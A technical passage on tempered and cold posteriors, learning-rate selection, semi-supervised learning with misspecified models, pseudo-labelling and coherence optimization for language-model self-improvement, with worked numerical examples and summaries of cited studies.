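The loss can be anything, such as the number of mistakes, and the learner needs no model of the noise. But doubling every loss leaves the best hypothesis unchanged, so the loss alone can't determine the learning rate η, and someone has to choose it. In the running classification example, this update finds the good classifier if the penalty per mistake is less than about 2.08 bits, which corresponds to η below 1.44. MDL fails there because it estimates each classifier's noise rate from the training data, which makes it overrate classifiers that make no mistakes on that data.

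In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) compared SafeBayes with three other ways to choose η. They mainly measured how often a 95% credible region, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, contains the right parameter values. This frequency is called coverage. Holmes and Walker choose η so that the expected information gain equals what standard Bayes would gain if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin use the bootstrap to find the η at which a 95% credible region has 95% coverage.

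In the hardest regression test, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the 5% of points with the highest values of one predictor and 0.1 or less for the rest. Each figure is an average over 1,000 data sets.

| Method | η, 100 points | Coverage, 100 points | η, 400 points | Coverage, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
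| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The methods had the same squared error at each sample size, so the learning rate changed the size of the regions but hardly moved the estimates. In the mildest of the three tests with uneven noise, all four methods had at least 89% coverage, but in the middle test, coverage for the method of Lyddon and colleagues fell to 76% with 100 points. Heavy-tailed noise also caused little trouble, except for that method.

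None of the methods worked in the hardest logistic regression test. Wu and Martin estimated how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient feels better, using a model with the wrong curve relating the two. With 100 simulated patients, the 95% intervals contained the right threshold about 73–75% of the time. With 400 patients, this fell to 23–29% because the intervals became narrower around a wrong value. Changing η can widen an interval, but it can't correct a model whose best hypothesis gives the wrong answer.

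Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic model and updated the threshold directly, using the number of misclassified patients as the loss. With 400 patients, Syring and Martin's method gave η = 0.23 and 96% coverage, while SafeBayes gave η = 0.97 and 62% coverage. The SafeBayes estimates had a lower mean squared error, however, at 0.08 against 0.19.

This comparison favours a method designed to achieve correct coverage, which Martin helped to invent, and Wu and Martin acknowledge that its success is unsurprising. They also say that nobody has proved that the method works. SafeBayes is designed instead to find hypotheses that predict well, but their results are still a reason not to treat the SafeBayes posterior as a reliable measure of uncertainty.

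Miller and Dunson (2019) arrived at tempering by another route. Their coarsened posterior assumes only that the observed data are close to data the model could have produced, instead of being exactly such data. If closeness means KL divergence, this is approximately the same as using

η = α / (α + n),

where α reflects how closely the model is expected to fit. The effective number of observations, ηn, can then never exceed α. With α = 100, 1,000 observations count as 91 and 10,000 count as 99.

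Unlike a fixed learning rate, an η that shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size keeps the learner from becoming falsely certain of one of several equally wrong models. For a fair coin and the 20% and 80% hypotheses, typical log odds after 1,000 tosses fall from 63 bits to about 6, and after 10,000 tosses they are about 2. But the learner can't become certain of a better hypothesis either. If the real coin lands heads 30% of the time, the 20% hypothesis's expected lead over the fair-coin hypothesis never exceeds 7.8 bits. In classification, this η corresponds to a complexity weight that grows in proportion to the sample size, which Zhu and Srebro found can make the learner ignore its data.

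### Tempering in large samples

In many ordinary models, tempering has almost no effect on predictions once there are enough data. Suppose a model assumes normal data with a known variance σ² and starts with a flat prior on the mean. After n observations, its prediction for the next one has variance

σ² × [1 + 1/(ηn)].

With 1,000 observations, lowering η from 1 to 1/4 doubles the width of the interval for the mean but increases the standard deviation of the prediction by only 0.15%.

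McLatchie and colleagues recently established a general result of this kind. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) also cites a result that, when the learning rate η is bounded, the predictions converge to those of the single best-fitting hypothesis. Checking predictions may therefore reveal little about which learning rate to use. In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check, which compares the data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard normal linear model their check can't distinguish between learning rates at any sample size.

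These results are consistent with the regression experiments, where there were about as many possible coefficients as informative data points and the posterior had not yet settled. They don't apply to the Grünwald-Langford problem, where the posterior never settles. Tempering changes predictions most when the class is large compared with the data.

How η changes as data accumulate depends on the method used to select it. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a small linear regression with up to 5,000 points, using both the right model and one that omitted a relevant predictor. The η chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant in both cases. When the model was wrong, the η chosen by cross-validation with the mixture's log loss shrank roughly like 1/n, so extra data barely increased the effective sample size.

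Ray and colleagues also proved that the tempered posterior keeps its usual bell shape in large samples if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For its average to remain as good as the ordinary best-fitting estimate, η must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. In their regression example, the prior pulls the estimate away from the best fit by an amount proportional to 1/(ηn), while chance error is proportional to 1/√n. At η = 1/√n, the two are of similar size. Many worst-case guarantees require learning rates of this order, including the one Zhu and Srebro recommend for classification. In an ordinary regression, that protection would therefore noticeably reduce accuracy, which is a reason to look for a larger η when the data allow it, as SafeBayes does.

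## Neural networks that predict better with an exponent above 1

The remedy for the regression and classification failures was to give the data less weight, as SafeBayes does when it picks a learning rate η below 1. Neural networks are also wrong models, but Bayesian versions of them often predict better with η above 1, which amounts to counting each observation more than once. Most proposed explanations involve a model that assumes more label noise than the data contain.

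### The cold posterior effect

A neural network's predictions depend on many adjustable weights. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of them. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior over all settings and averages their predictions, usually by sampling settings from the posterior. Researchers write the exponent η as 1/T, where T is the temperature, so T = 0.01 means η = 100. They call a posterior with T below 1 "cold".

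Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested two networks in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* A ResNet-20 sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes after training on 50,000 of them, and a CNN-LSTM classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the Bayesian image network was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 92.22% after ordinary training, and the review network was right 81.95% of the time. Lowering T below 1/10 clearly improved the Bayesian image network, and even at T = 1/10,000 it did better than ordinary training. The review network did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2.

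Several earlier papers had used temperatures below 1 without drawing much attention to it. In one of them, the low temperature resulted from a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

They first suspected that inaccurate sampling caused the effect. But when they generated data from small networks, so that the model and prior were correct, T = 1 worked best with their sampler, as theory requires. In the large networks, the effect remained when they drew more samples or changed the number of images per training step. The remaining suspects were the prior and the likelihood.

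### Cold and tempered posteriors

For weights w and data D, a cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T:

P_cold(w|D) ∝ [P(D|w) × P(w)]^(1/T).

A tempered posterior, the kind used in SafeBayes, raises only the likelihood:

P_tempered(w|D) ∝ P(D|w)^(1/T) × P(w).

Cold and tempered posteriors are closely related under the usual prior, which is a bell curve centred at zero for each weight. Raising a bell curve of variance v to the power 1/T gives a bell curve of variance Tv, so a cold posterior at T = 0.01 is the same as a tempered posterior with a prior variance 100 times smaller. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the distinction hardly matters in practice if the researcher also tries many prior variances.

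The difference between tempering and cooling matters for MDL because tempering changes the balance between fit and complexity, while cooling doesn't. Under cooling, the most probable single hypothesis is therefore the same at every T. Cooling can still help a network by moving probability to the best weight settings, which may otherwise have little total probability compared with the far more numerous settings that fit slightly worse.

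### A model that expects too many wrong labels

Suppose a learner assumes that 20% of labels are wrong, when only 1% are. It must choose between a simple rule, which takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 6% of inputs, and a detailed rule, which takes 30 bits and is always right. On 100 training examples, the simple rule disagrees with about seven labels and the detailed rule with one.

The penalty for each disagreement should be log(0.99/0.01), or 6.63 bits, but the learner's assumption makes it log(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. An exponent of 6.63/2, about 3.3, corrects this exactly.

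| Rule | Disagreements | Total bits, η = 1 | Total bits, tempered, η = 3.3 | Total bits, cold, 1/T = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 56.2 | 162.4 | 185.4 |
| Detailed | 1 | 64.2 | 142.8 | 211.8 |

Standard Bayes favors the simple rule by 8 bits, but tempering favors the detailed one. Cooling also multiplies the number of bits needed to name each rule, so it only makes the learner more certain of the simple rule, which is the worse one. With about 170 examples, standard Bayes would choose the detailed rule too, so the wrong noise level delays learning here but doesn't cause inconsistency. If the learner assumed 1% wrong labels and the real figure were 20%, the right exponent would be 2/6.63, or about 0.3.

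The same thing happens in a continuous model. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) generated 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them by Gaussian process regression, a method that puts a prior directly on curves. When the model assumed the correct noise, T = 1 gave the lowest log loss. The best T was below 1 when the model assumed a standard deviation of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. They could compute these posteriors exactly, so sampling error can't explain why the best T differed from 1.

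Image classifiers have no obvious setting for label noise, but they still make an assumption about it. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, consider a model with C classes that initially treats all possible class probabilities for an image as equally plausible. After seeing the image's label once, its average probability for that label is

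(1 + η) / (C + η).

With 100 classes and η = 1, the model gives a label it has just been shown a probability of only 2/101, or about 2%. With η = 100, the probability is 50.5%. These figures only illustrate the problem, because a real network's prior is not uniform. But CIFAR-10's labels are almost all correct, so a model that allows for a lot of label noise will fit them too loosely.

### Labels that several people agreed on

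*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) explains why the labels are so clean. CIFAR-10's creators told their labellers to leave out doubtful images. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if S independent labellers all choose the same class. If each labeller would choose class y with probability p, all S choose it with probability p^S, so the correct likelihood has an exponent of S.

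This also answers the objection that tempered probabilities don't add up to 1. If a labeller says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, three labellers agree on "cat" with probability 0.729 and on "dog" with probability 0.001. The missing 0.27 is the chance that they disagree and the image is thrown out. With an exponent below 1, the powered probabilities add up to more than 1, so they can't be interpreted this way. The argument also requires labellers to judge independently, and a model labelling its own data would have trouble doing that.

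Aitchison tested the theory in three ways. The first used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with labels from about 50 people. Lowering the temperature greatly improved a network trained on one label per image but hardly helped one trained on all 50. This is weak evidence for curation in particular, because 50 labels per image make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which would help whatever the reason for needing a larger exponent.

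The second test used galaxy photographs that volunteers had classified. Cooling cut the error to about a third on the images they agreed on most, but changed it by only about 20% on a random selection. In the third test, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Low temperatures then helped less and, with enough noise, made predictions worse. Both results are what we would expect if the exponent corrects an exaggerated noise level.

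Noci and colleagues produced the effect by curating data in a controlled experiment but did not find it in a real curated dataset. The galaxy results showed a small benefit from cooling without any curation, so something other than curation must contribute.

### Altered copies of the images

Researchers usually train image networks on randomly flipped or shifted copies of each picture, which is called data augmentation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) argued in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that data augmentation was largely responsible for the original finding. When they ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without it, the effect disappeared.

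They also used 512 specialised chips to sample the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is very accurate but very slow. For CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. At T = 1 and without data augmentation, the Bayesian network was more accurate than an average of 50 separately trained networks.

Kapoor and colleagues worked out why augmentation matters. If each image has K possible versions and the trainer picks one at random at every step, the sampler ends up with the likelihood

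∏ P(y | version j of the image, w)^(1/K), for j = 1, …, K.

Each version counts as only 1/K of an observation. If the versions were as informative as K separate images, this weighting would be an unintended learning rate of 1/K, and T = 1/K would undo it. If all the versions were identical, 1/K would be the right weight. Real augmentations fall between these extremes. In the experiments, simple flips worked best at T = 1, random crops at T between 0.01 and 0.1, and a much more varied set of distortions at T = 0.0001 or below.

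*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) likewise concludes that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the error that augmentation introduces. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models with a proper likelihood for augmented images, and low temperatures still helped. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a proper likelihood can still be wrong, since the labellers did not look at all the altered versions. They propose instead a prior under which each training image clearly belongs to one class, without specifying which. With this prior, CIFAR-10 accuracy was almost the same at every temperature, even with augmentation, while the standard model needed T = 0.001.

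The results on film reviews are harder to explain, because nobody augmented the reviews. Wenzel and colleagues found that low temperatures helped, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best for both accuracy and log loss. The two teams used different samplers and prior variances that differed by a factor of 40, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

### Priors and approximations

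The standard prior for a network's weights has odd consequences. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from it, a typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the need for a low temperature, and the best temperature was lower for larger networks.

Noci and colleagues varied the size of the dataset to separate the effects of the prior from those of the likelihood. A prior's influence fades as data accumulate, so a bad prior should do the most harm when data are scarce, whereas curation should call for the same temperature at any dataset size. Their experiments on random subsets strongly linked the improvement from an exponent above 1 to the prior. They concluded that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce this improvement alone, and that a single cause is unlikely in practice.

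Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that changing the prior's shape makes little difference for fast approximate methods. They combined four simple families of priors with seven methods on three image datasets, without augmentation. The results were nearly the same across the four families but differed greatly between methods. Low temperatures helped most with mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by giving every weight its own independent bell curve. They mattered much less for methods that train a group of networks and push them apart.

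One possible reason, which Cheng and colleagues cite, is that the independent bell curves can make predictions too spread out, and cooling partly compensates. In that case the exponent corrects for the approximation, and its best value is little evidence about the model itself. This explanation fits less well with Kapoor and colleagues' earlier suggestion that curation, augmentation and bad priors all matter through the assumed level of noise. Cheng and colleagues kept the settings within each prior family fixed, so a prior designed for a particular network might still help.

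The effect also occurs outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian neural networks learning simple video games by trial and error scored better at lower temperatures.

### Fine-tuning language models

Bayesian methods for large language models usually start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. They put a posterior on only the added weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) applied this approach to models with up to 30 billion parameters. It improved log loss, with accuracy comparable to that of other methods.

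The posterior's spread depends on the prior here too. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) describes a way to set the prior's width before fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, the method predicted better than a single set of fine-tuned weights in all 46 runs. It also beat a prior chosen by marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples.

Neither result shows which exponent on the likelihood is best for a language model. Temperature scaling, a common technique, doesn't show this either, despite its name. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that it multiplies a finished model's output scores by a fitted number and involves no posterior over weights. It can also make predictions worse when data are scarce. In the RoBERTa experiments with 64 examples, 13 of which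 were held back to fit that number, it increased log loss for every method.

### Which way to move the exponent

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) proves that a wrong model produces the cold posterior effect only if the standard posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. Raising η in the tempered posterior can only lower the average log loss on the training data, because it moves probability towards hypotheses that fit those data better. A closer fit helps on new data only if the learner was not already fitting too much noise.

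In the regression experiments that showed hypercompression, standard Bayes had the opposite problem, and an exponent above 1 would have made its overfitting worse.

In a regression with normal noise of fixed variance σ², raising the likelihood to the power η has the same effect on the posterior as changing the assumed variance to σ²/η. Grünwald and van Ommen prevented the regression failure by fixing σ² at three times its best value, which in effect meant using a learning rate of 1/3. Assuming too much label noise in an image network similarly reduces the weight of the data, though unintentionally, and an exponent above 1 restores the proper weight.

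A learner therefore needs to test exponents both above and below 1, using observations it hasn't yet learned from. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments tried only values of η from 1 down, and Cheng and colleagues tried only values from 1 up, so neither search could have found that an exponent on the other side of 1 predicted better.

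## Unlabelled data that makes a wrong classifier worse

In the failures described so far, every label came from outside the learner. A semi-supervised learner gets labels for only some of its examples and guesses the rest, which resembles the later practice of training language models on their own answers. Unlabelled examples help on average when the learner's model is correct, but when it is wrong they can make the classifier worse than one trained on the labelled examples alone.

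Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that unlabelled data can make a wrong classifier worse even when more labelled examples would reduce its error. Cozman and Cohen gave a fuller account in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006). They wanted to explain why researchers sometimes found that unlabelled data did harm in face detection, text classification and other tasks, when theoretical work had repeatedly concluded that it should help.

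### What the estimate converges to

Their analysis covers generative classifiers, which assign a probability p(x, y|θ) to each pair of input x and label y, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. Summing over the possible labels gives the probability of an unlabelled input, p(x|θ) = Σ_y p(x, y|θ), so maximum likelihood can use both labelled and unlabelled examples. The usual method is the EM algorithm, which estimates the probability of each possible label for the unlabelled inputs, refits the model using those probabilities, and repeats.

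Suppose each example keeps its label with probability λ, whatever the example is. A labelled example adds log p(x, y|θ) to the log likelihood and an unlabelled one adds log p(x|θ). As the data grow, the average approaches its expected value, and under standard conditions the estimate converges to the θ that maximises

λ E[log p(x, y|θ)] + (1−λ) E[log p(x|θ)].

Since log p(x, y|θ) = log p(x|θ) + log p(y|x, θ), this is the same as maximising

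E[log p(x|θ)] + λ E[log p(y|x, θ)].

The fit to the inputs always has full weight, while λ acts as a learning rate only on the labels. If 1% of the examples have labels, saving one bit per input counts as much as saving 100 bits per label.

When the model is correct, the true parameters maximise both terms, so the limit is the same for every λ above zero. With no labels, the learner can't tell which group is which. When the model is wrong, different parameters can maximise the two terms, and adding unlabelled data moves the estimate towards the parameters that best describe the inputs. Cozman and Cohen note that the same reasoning applies to Bayesian estimates in large samples.

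The formula assumes that labels go missing at random. *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (2026) extends the analysis to cases where uncertain labels are more likely to be missing. It also allows for errors in both the model of the labels and the model of why they are missing.

### Better at describing inputs, worse at predicting labels

Cozman and Cohen illustrate the problem with a made-up task, predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Half of the babies are girls. The craving is absent in 80% of mothers expecting girls and 10% of those expecting boys. Weight gain depends only on the craving, with 70% of mothers without it and 20% of mothers with it gaining less than 15 pounds. The best rule ignores weight gain, predicts a girl whenever the mother has no craving and a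 boy otherwise, and is wrong 15% of the time.

The learner uses naive Bayes, which wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are independent once the baby's sex is known. It is given the craving rates and has to estimate the rest. From labelled data, it correctly estimates that 60% of mothers expecting girls and 25% of those expecting boys have a small weight gain. Its probabilities are somewhat wrong, but its predictions match those of the best rule.

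If almost all the data are unlabelled, those two estimates become 78% and 7%. With these values the model reproduces the frequencies of all four combinations of craving and weight gain exactly, so no other parameters could fit the inputs better. But it now predicts a girl when the mother had a craving and gained little weight, although 82% of such babies are boys. Its error rate is 22%.

Solving the limit formula for intermediate values of λ gives this table. The second column is the KL divergence of the model's input frequencies from the true ones.

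| Share of examples with labels | Extra bits per input | Estimated chance of a girl, given craving and small weight gain | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.052 | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.027 | 42% | 15% |
| 25% | 0.012 | 49% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.004 | 57% | 22% |
| Almost 0% | 0 | 71% | 22% |

The prediction changes when there are about 3.5 unlabelled examples for each labelled one. A learner with a large labelled set can therefore triple its data with unlabelled examples here without losing accuracy, but adding enough to pass that ratio lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

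This failure occurs with only three parameters to estimate, whereas MDL in the Grünwald-Langford problem was misled by infinitely many competing hypotheses. The learner finds the best values by its own criterion, but that criterion depends mostly on how well the model fits the inputs. An ordinary learning rate η wouldn't help, because raising the whole likelihood to the power η multiplies both terms of the log-likelihood by η and leaves the maximum where it was.

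### When unlabelled data help anyway

Unlabelled data can sometimes help even when the model is wrong. In another of Cozman and Cohen's examples, each class is a two-dimensional bell curve, and the learner wrongly assumes the two coordinates are uncorrelated in both classes. If their real correlation in one class is 0.8, the error rises from 7.4% with labelled data to 8.1% with unlabelled data, while the best straight boundary has an error of 7.0%. If the correlation is −0.8, unlabelled data improve the classifier. At −0.2, the error is lowest when about 8% of the examples have labels. The learner would have to know the real correlation to predict which of these will happen.

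In their experiments, too, unlabelled data sometimes helped and sometimes harmed. When they generated data that satisfied the assumptions of naive Bayes, adding unlabelled data reduced the error. When they let each attribute also depend on one other attribute, adding unlabelled data could increase the error. With 49 attributes, unlabelled data helped a learner that had few labels and harmed one that had many. They found the same pattern in the real data set Adult, where unlabelled data helped a learner with 30 labelled examples.

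When an estimate comes from only 30 labelled examples, its error is mostly due to chance, and unlabelled data can reduce this chance error by more than they increase the systematic error. With thousands of labels, the chance error is already small, so the systematic error dominates. This may be why unlabelled data have often helped in text classification, where models have thousands of attributes and labels are scarce.

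Cozman and Cohen treat any harm from unlabelled data as evidence that the current model is wrong, and they recommend looking for a better one. *Towards well-specified semi-supervised model-based classifiers via structural adaptation* (2017) similarly treats a growing gap between different fits of the same model as a sign that the model is wrong. Letting attributes depend on each other sometimes removed the harm entirely. Cozman and Cohen also advise training a classifier on the labelled data alone and using cross-validation to check whether the semi-supervised one is better.

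### Giving unlabelled examples less weight

A simpler correction multiplies the unlabelled part of the log likelihood by a weight below 1. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (2000), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, proposed both this weighting and a richer model with several subtopics per class for cases where the original model's assumptions fail. On three real text tasks, unlabelled documents reduced the error by up to 30%.

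In the baby example with 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, any weight below about 0.35 restores the 15% error rate. With 100,000 unlabelled cases, the weight must be below 0.035. No fixed weight is safe for every amount of unlabelled data, much as no fixed learning rate was safe for every classification problem.

The weight can also reflect how relevant the unlabelled data are. *Incorporating sparse labels into hidden Markov models using weighted likelihoods* (2024) cites a theory in which the weight depends on how closely the distributions of the unlabelled and labelled data match. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) gives each observation its own exponent, equal to its reliability, so an observation with reliability 0.3 adds 0.3 to the count for its label. This version of tempering can discount doubtful evidence while keeping good evidence at full weight, but only if the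 reliabilities are accurate.

Another chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* uses an exponent to search for better parameters. Its method, deterministic annealing, starts with the exponent at 0.02 and raises it by 1% at each step until it reaches 1. With ten labelled documents from five computing newsgroups, annealing found more probable models than EM did, but its accuracy was only 51%, against 58% for EM. Many of its clusters were matched to the wrong class, and correcting those matches would have raised its accuracy to 67%. The low exponent had weakened the influence of all the data, including the labels that tied the clusters to the classes.

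### Confident predictions and low-density boundaries

A discriminative classifier models only p(y|x, θ), not the distribution of the inputs. This avoids the pull in the limit formula, but unlabelled data then have no effect on the likelihood, because the probabilities of the possible labels always add up to 1. To learn from unlabelled inputs, the learner needs an assumption connecting them to the labels.

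Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, assume that the classes overlap little, so a good classifier should be confident about most inputs. They maximise

(log likelihood of the known labels) − w × (total entropy of the predictions on unlabelled inputs).

The entropy of a prediction is the expected number of bits needed to encode a label drawn from it. Minimising it tends to move the boundary between classes away from crowded regions, where many inputs would get uncertain predictions, and into sparse ones. This is the right place for the boundary if each cluster of inputs belongs to one class, an condition known as the cluster assumption. But minimising entropy favours confident predictions whether or not they are correct. A classifier that confidently gave every input the same label would have zero entropy, and only the loss on the labelled examples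 would penalise it.

Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy minimisation on two bell-shaped classes in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 settings, its error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same kind of classifier without unlabelled data and 15.6% for a generative model trained with EM. The generative model was correct here, but it had many more parameters to estimate. They then made 2% of the examples outliers, which made the generative model slightly wrong. Unlabelled data at first reduced the generative model's error and then increased it, while entropy minimisation kept improving. At every sample size, the generative model did worse than a classifier that ignored the unlabelled data.

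In the last test, the true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters, which violates the cluster assumption. The generative model's error rose steadily with the amount of unlabelled data. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labels alone, because the labelled examples showed that the assumption was false and cross-validation therefore set w close to zero.

Self-training corresponds to w = 1 in their analysis. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes a well-known version for neural networks. Each update uses the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label. If that class has probability 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or 0.15 bits, while the entropy of a two-class prediction is 0.47 bits. Both fall to zero as the probability approaches 1, and Lee describes the method as in effect equivalent to entropy minimisation.

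Lee kept the weight on these pseudo-labels at zero early in training and raised it gradually, because too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled data. On handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. Digits suit the cluster assumption, since most images of a 3 look more like other 3s than like 8s. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes most later techniques in the field as improvements on Lee's.

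### When neighbours can correct wrong labels

Training on wrong pseudo-labels can produce a classifier that is more accurate than the one that wrote them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved this under two assumptions. The neighbours of an image are, roughly, the images that small changes or data augmentation can connect to it. Separation requires that few neighbours belong to different classes. Expansion requires that every small enough set V of examples from a class has a larger neighbourhood:

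P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1), with c above 1.

Suppose 20% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels and c = 3. The neighbourhood of the mistakes then covers at least 60% of the class, so at least 40% of the class consists of correctly labelled neighbours. A classifier that gives neighbours the same label must either correct the mistakes or mislabel this larger group too. Mislabelling the group fits the pseudo-labels less well, so training favours correcting the mistakes.

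The proof requires a training objective that rewards both agreement with the pseudo-labels and consistency between neighbours. When there are no labels at all, Wei and colleagues require the classifier to assign enough examples to each class, so it can't give every example the same answer. The classifier can then recover the classes, but it can't tell which name belongs to which class.

These assumptions are hard to check because expansion is a property of the whole distribution, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues used an image generator to argue that expansion is realistic. The baby example violates separation because boys and girls share the same inputs. Expansion fails if part of a class is an isolated cluster. If the first classifier mislabels that whole cluster, there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct it.

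### Methods that promise not to do worse

"Safe" semi-supervised methods aim to do at least as well as training on the labelled data alone. *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) scores each candidate classifier by its gain in likelihood over the supervised solution, using the labelling of the unlabelled data that makes this gain smallest. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. The supervised solution scores zero, so the chosen classifier's likelihood on the training data can't be lower than the supervised solution's, whatever the missing labels are. Its error rate could still be higher, because a classifier with a higher likelihood can misclassify more points.

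*Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) reports that, despite extensive research on safety, unlabelled data still sometimes bring no benefit or do significant harm in real applications. Some of the apparent harm may come from badly designed tests, however. Many safe methods try to exclude unlabelled examples of classes absent from the labelled data. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) reports that earlier tests added these examples in place of relevant ones. When the relevant examples stayed the same, the unfamiliar ones didn't necessarily reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it.

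*A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) explains that unlabelled data can't improve a correct regression model. If the true relationship is a straight line, its slope is the same wherever the inputs lie. If the relationship is curved, a straight-line model is wrong, and the best line depends on where the inputs lie. Unlabelled data provide that information, so they can improve the wrong model.

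*Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) finds that, with many predictors, a straightforward method of using unlabelled data improves on the supervised estimate only if the learner can estimate the true average outcome for each input well enough. Otherwise the unlabelled data can make the estimate less precise. The paper proposes another estimator that is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the supervised one in large samples. Like the other safe methods, it needs real labels because it falls back on the supervised estimate.

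## Coherence optimization as description-length regularization

Some methods for training language models on their own answers raise accuracy without labels. To explain this, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that debate, bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization all search, at least approximately, for the answers that a pretrained model can encode in the fewest bits. This preference for short descriptions can then prevent overfitting, as a complexity penalty does in ordinary learning.

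### The code length of a whole labelling

Qiu and colleagues score each labelling by its coherence, which is minus its code length L:

coherence = Σ log P(answer n | answers 1 to n−1).

The probabilities come from a pretrained model that has the earlier answers in its prompt or has trained on them.

Their example has two questions: which sauce someone puts on burgers, and which sauce they have with fries. The model gives the combinations these probabilities:

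| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup with fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce with fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

If the model answers each question separately, it never chooses mayonnaise, because mayonnaise has a probability of 30% for both burgers and fries, while mustard has 35% for burgers and ketchup has 35% for fries. But anyone who has mayonnaise with one has it with the other, so mayonnaise for both has a coherence of log 0.3, or −1.74. Every other combination has a coherence of −2.51 or less.

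The most coherent labelling here isn't the most accurate, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Answering mayonnaise to both questions gets 30% right on average, while answering mustard and ketchup gets 35%. Maximising coherence gives the best chance of getting every answer right at once, which can mean getting fewer right on average.

### Searching with a Gibbs sampler

A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^100 labellings, far too many to compare. Qiu and colleagues search them with a Gibbs sampler, a standard statistical algorithm:

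1. Start with any labelling.
2. Pick a question at random and remove its answer.
3. Compute the model's probability for each possible answer, given the answers to all the other questions.
4. Raise these probabilities to the power β, rescale them to add up to 1, and draw a new answer.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the long run, the sampler visits each labelling in proportion to 2^(β × coherence). It visits the labelling "mayonnaise for both" 30% of the time at β = 1, and should visit it 68% of the time at β = 4.

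This result requires that the order of the questions not affect the coherence, which is only roughly true of language models, and that the sampler be able to get from any labelling to any other by changing one answer at a time. The sauce example fails the second condition, because moving from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise for both means passing through a combination with probability zero. Even without zero probabilities, a high β favours the most coherent labelling but can make it almost impossible to reach. If each intermediate combination had a probability of 0.1%, a new burger answer drawn while the fries answer is ketchup would be mayonnaise about once in 350 draws at β = 1, and once in two billion at β = 4.

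### Debate, bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization

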